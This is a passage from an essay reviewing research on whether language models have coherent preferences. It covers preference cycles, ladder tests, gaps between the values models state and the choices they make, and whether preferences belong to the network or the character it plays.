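Like Mazeika and colleagues, Wang and colleagues found fewer cycles in more capable models. On the Quora questions, the correlation between capability and the chance of a cycle was −0.67. Some of this correlation comes from models that favour options in one position. In a third experiment, which offered tasks from real occupations, Llama 3.3 70B had odds of 257 to 1 of picking the first of two equally attractive tasks. Without the most biased models, the correlation was −0.60 for the questions and only −0.25 for the occupational tasks, where it was no longer statistically significant. Wang and colleagues prefer to include the biased models because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it.

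Ajayi and colleagues' results contradict this less directly than they seem to. Suppose a model gives every outcome a score, but each score can shift by up to one point depending on what the outcome appears next to. Three outcomes with scores of 0, 5 and 10 can never form a cycle, because two shifts of one point can't close a gap of five. But if the versions in a ladder score 4.7, 5.0 and 5.3, and each is compared with an outcome that scores 5, the shifts can easily make the model choose the worst version and reject the best. Such a model would have few cycles among outcomes as different as a parrot and a new law, but would still fail many ladders.

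A model can fail the ladder test by having cyclic preferences, such as preferring the better generator to the ordinary one, the ordinary one to the mug, and the mug to the better one. It also fails if it chooses the ordinary generator over the mug 90 percent of the time but the better generator over the mug only 80 percent of the time. These preferences aren't cyclic, because the model prefers the generator to the mug in both cases.

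The two studies also compare different things. Wang and colleagues compared capability across 20 models from ten companies, whereas the ladder study's main size comparison used three models from one. A trend can hold across companies even if it fails within a single model family. Some disagreement remains over Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-5.4, which appear in both studies. Llama had the lowest capability score in Wang and colleagues' list and GPT-5.4 tied for the highest, yet Llama passed 60.0 percent of its ladder curves without reasoning, slightly more than GPT-5.4 passed with reasoning.

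Neither study tested people on the same choices, so we can't say whether the models are unusually incoherent. Ajayi and colleagues think we should be sceptical about claims that models have coherent values until some model passes nearly every curve in every subject. That seems too demanding a condition for having preferences. Most of the Dutch adults violated the consistency axiom at least once, and the woman who can't taste one grain of sugar might well fail a ladder of coffee cups. But it still matters that a model fails a ladder if someone relies on it to respond sensibly when one option improves.

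### What models say and what they choose

People often act against what they say they want, and several studies have looked for a similar gap in models. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models 23 general questions, each with ten paraphrases. They treated the answers as stated preferences and the models' choices in specific situations as revealed preferences. They measured the gap as the difference between how often a model favoured a principle in general and in specific cases, so 0 means no change and 1 means a complete reversal. The average gap was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

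Some of these gaps may come from the questions. One general question is whether people care more about looks than money when choosing a partner. The model then has to answer as Peter, who earns $80,000 and must choose between Veronica, who earns more, and Flora, who is more attractive. A model that thinks most people care more about looks can still have Peter choose Veronica without contradicting itself. Another general question is whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs. The follow-up presents a sentence about a nurse and allows only "she" or "he" to complete it, so the model can't give a neutral answer.

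Wang and colleagues object to calling these choices revealed preferences. In one of the situations, a model controls a car that will hit five people unless it swerves and kills one. The model probably doesn't believe it is driving a car, and nothing happens whatever it answers. On this view, Gu and colleagues compared two kinds of stated preference, one general and one specific. That comparison is still informative, but research on attitudes to birth control shows that people's answers to general questions also predict their specific behaviour poorly.

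Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) show in *Mind the Gap* how much the gap between a model's stated values and its choices in dilemmas depends on the answers the model is allowed to give. They had 24 models choose between pairs drawn from 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and then choose what to do in 3,000 dilemmas where such values conflict. This gave two rankings of the values per model. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

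When the models had to pick one of two answers throughout, the correlation varied greatly between models. The researchers then let the models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing values in general, and left these answers out of the ranking. The correlation rose in most cases, from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. Finally, they allowed the same answers in the dilemmas. Many models used them so often that the correlation fell to around zero or below.

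The rise suggests that a model's firmer preferences carry over from general questions to particular cases. Too few decisive answers remained at the end to support a ranking, so the final fall doesn't show that models act against their values. When comparing values in general, models gave a neutral answer at least 48 percent of the time. Such a model may be like the woman who can't rank the pyramids against the panda, and a forced answer may not reflect a preference it already had.

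Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own stated ranking into its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. This rarely brought the model's choices closer to the ranking and often moved them further from it. Wang and colleagues' objection also applies to this study, because the dilemmas are hypothetical.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), by Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, examines attempts to measure models' cultural values. Mahajan and colleagues cite it as evidence that forced choices between two answers are very sensitive to framing and generalise poorly. Mazeika and colleagues, however, found that the utilities they fitted to GPT-4o hardly changed when they translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options or placed the questions after long stretches of programming work. These findings are compatible, because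 an overall ranking of hundreds of outcomes can stay much the same even when many individual answers change. Mazeika and colleagues' checks also made the model choose one of two options, so they don't show what it would have done if it could have declined.

### The network or the character

When a model chooses Flora on Peter's behalf, we wouldn't normally say that the model prefers Flora. But the helpful assistant that answers most questions may be a character too. According to Ajayi and colleagues, Murray Shanahan and others have argued that a model learns to produce a vast number of characters and has no single stable identity. Later experiments suggest that a character is more than surface behaviour, because it corresponds to stable patterns inside the network.

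Mazeika and colleagues' own study shows that one network can produce many rankings. To compare models with politicians, they had Llama 3.3 70B answer policy questions as Bernie Sanders, Donald Trump and other public figures. The answers differed widely, with a clear divide between left and right. The same network also has a default ranking, which it produces when it isn't asked to play a particular person.

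An interpretationist such as Dennett could attribute preferences to anything whose behaviour we can predict better by doing so. The network seems to want opposite policies from one conversation to the next unless we include its instructions in our description, in which case each character it plays has fairly consistent preferences. For most purposes, then, we should attribute the preferences to the character, and people who use a model every day mainly need to know what the assistant character prefers.

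Some preferences might be the same in every character a model plays, which would give us a reason to attribute them to the network. We could test this by repeating the experiment on tedium with a model that plays an enthusiastic filing clerk. If the clerk still chose the shorter lists, we would need an explanation other than the character. Wang and colleagues think that aversion to tedium fits badly with the character of a helpful assistant. But the assistant may have picked it up from text by people, who often find sorting dull. The researchers had no versions of their models from before the assistant training to compare.

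Ajayi and colleagues tested GLM-4.5 before and after the training that produces the assistant. The model passed 10.1 percent of its curves before this training and 79.5 percent after it, which suggests that orderly preferences come largely from the training. The comparison is rough, because they scored the earlier version from the probabilities it assigned to the two answers and the trained version from the answers it gave.

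Developers can also change a model's preferences directly. Mazeika and colleagues simulated an assembly of citizens, using profiles from the US census, and trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer as the assembly would. The training raised the model's agreement with the assembly's majority from 73.2 to 90.6 percent of test questions. If we say that "Llama" has stable values, we need to specify which version we mean as well as which character.

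Sceptics such as Ajayi and colleagues doubt that current models value things coherently, and describe what they show as "inherited distributional regularity". On this view, a model ranks a cure above a coffee mug because people who write about them do, much as Block's machine praises trains because its programmers wrote down what his aunt would say. But a language model doesn't look up its answers in a list. Mazeika and colleagues could estimate an outcome's utility from the internal activity of larger models, though hardly at all from that of the smallest. This is some evidence that many of a larger model's answers depend on a common state, which Block's machine lacks.

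As with the recordings from monkeys, this is only a correlation, and the signal may represent something else, such as how pleasant people usually find the outcome. Researchers could test this by changing the signal and seeing whether the model's choices change as the utilities predict.

Another test is whether a model will work for what it says it prefers. Wang and colleagues report that Zhou and Ackerman tried in 2026 to improve models' work by offering them things they preferred, and found no reliable effect. A sceptic who thinks the preference rankings only describe how models answer questions about preferences would expect this result. It would also occur if the models didn't believe the offers or were already doing as well as they could.
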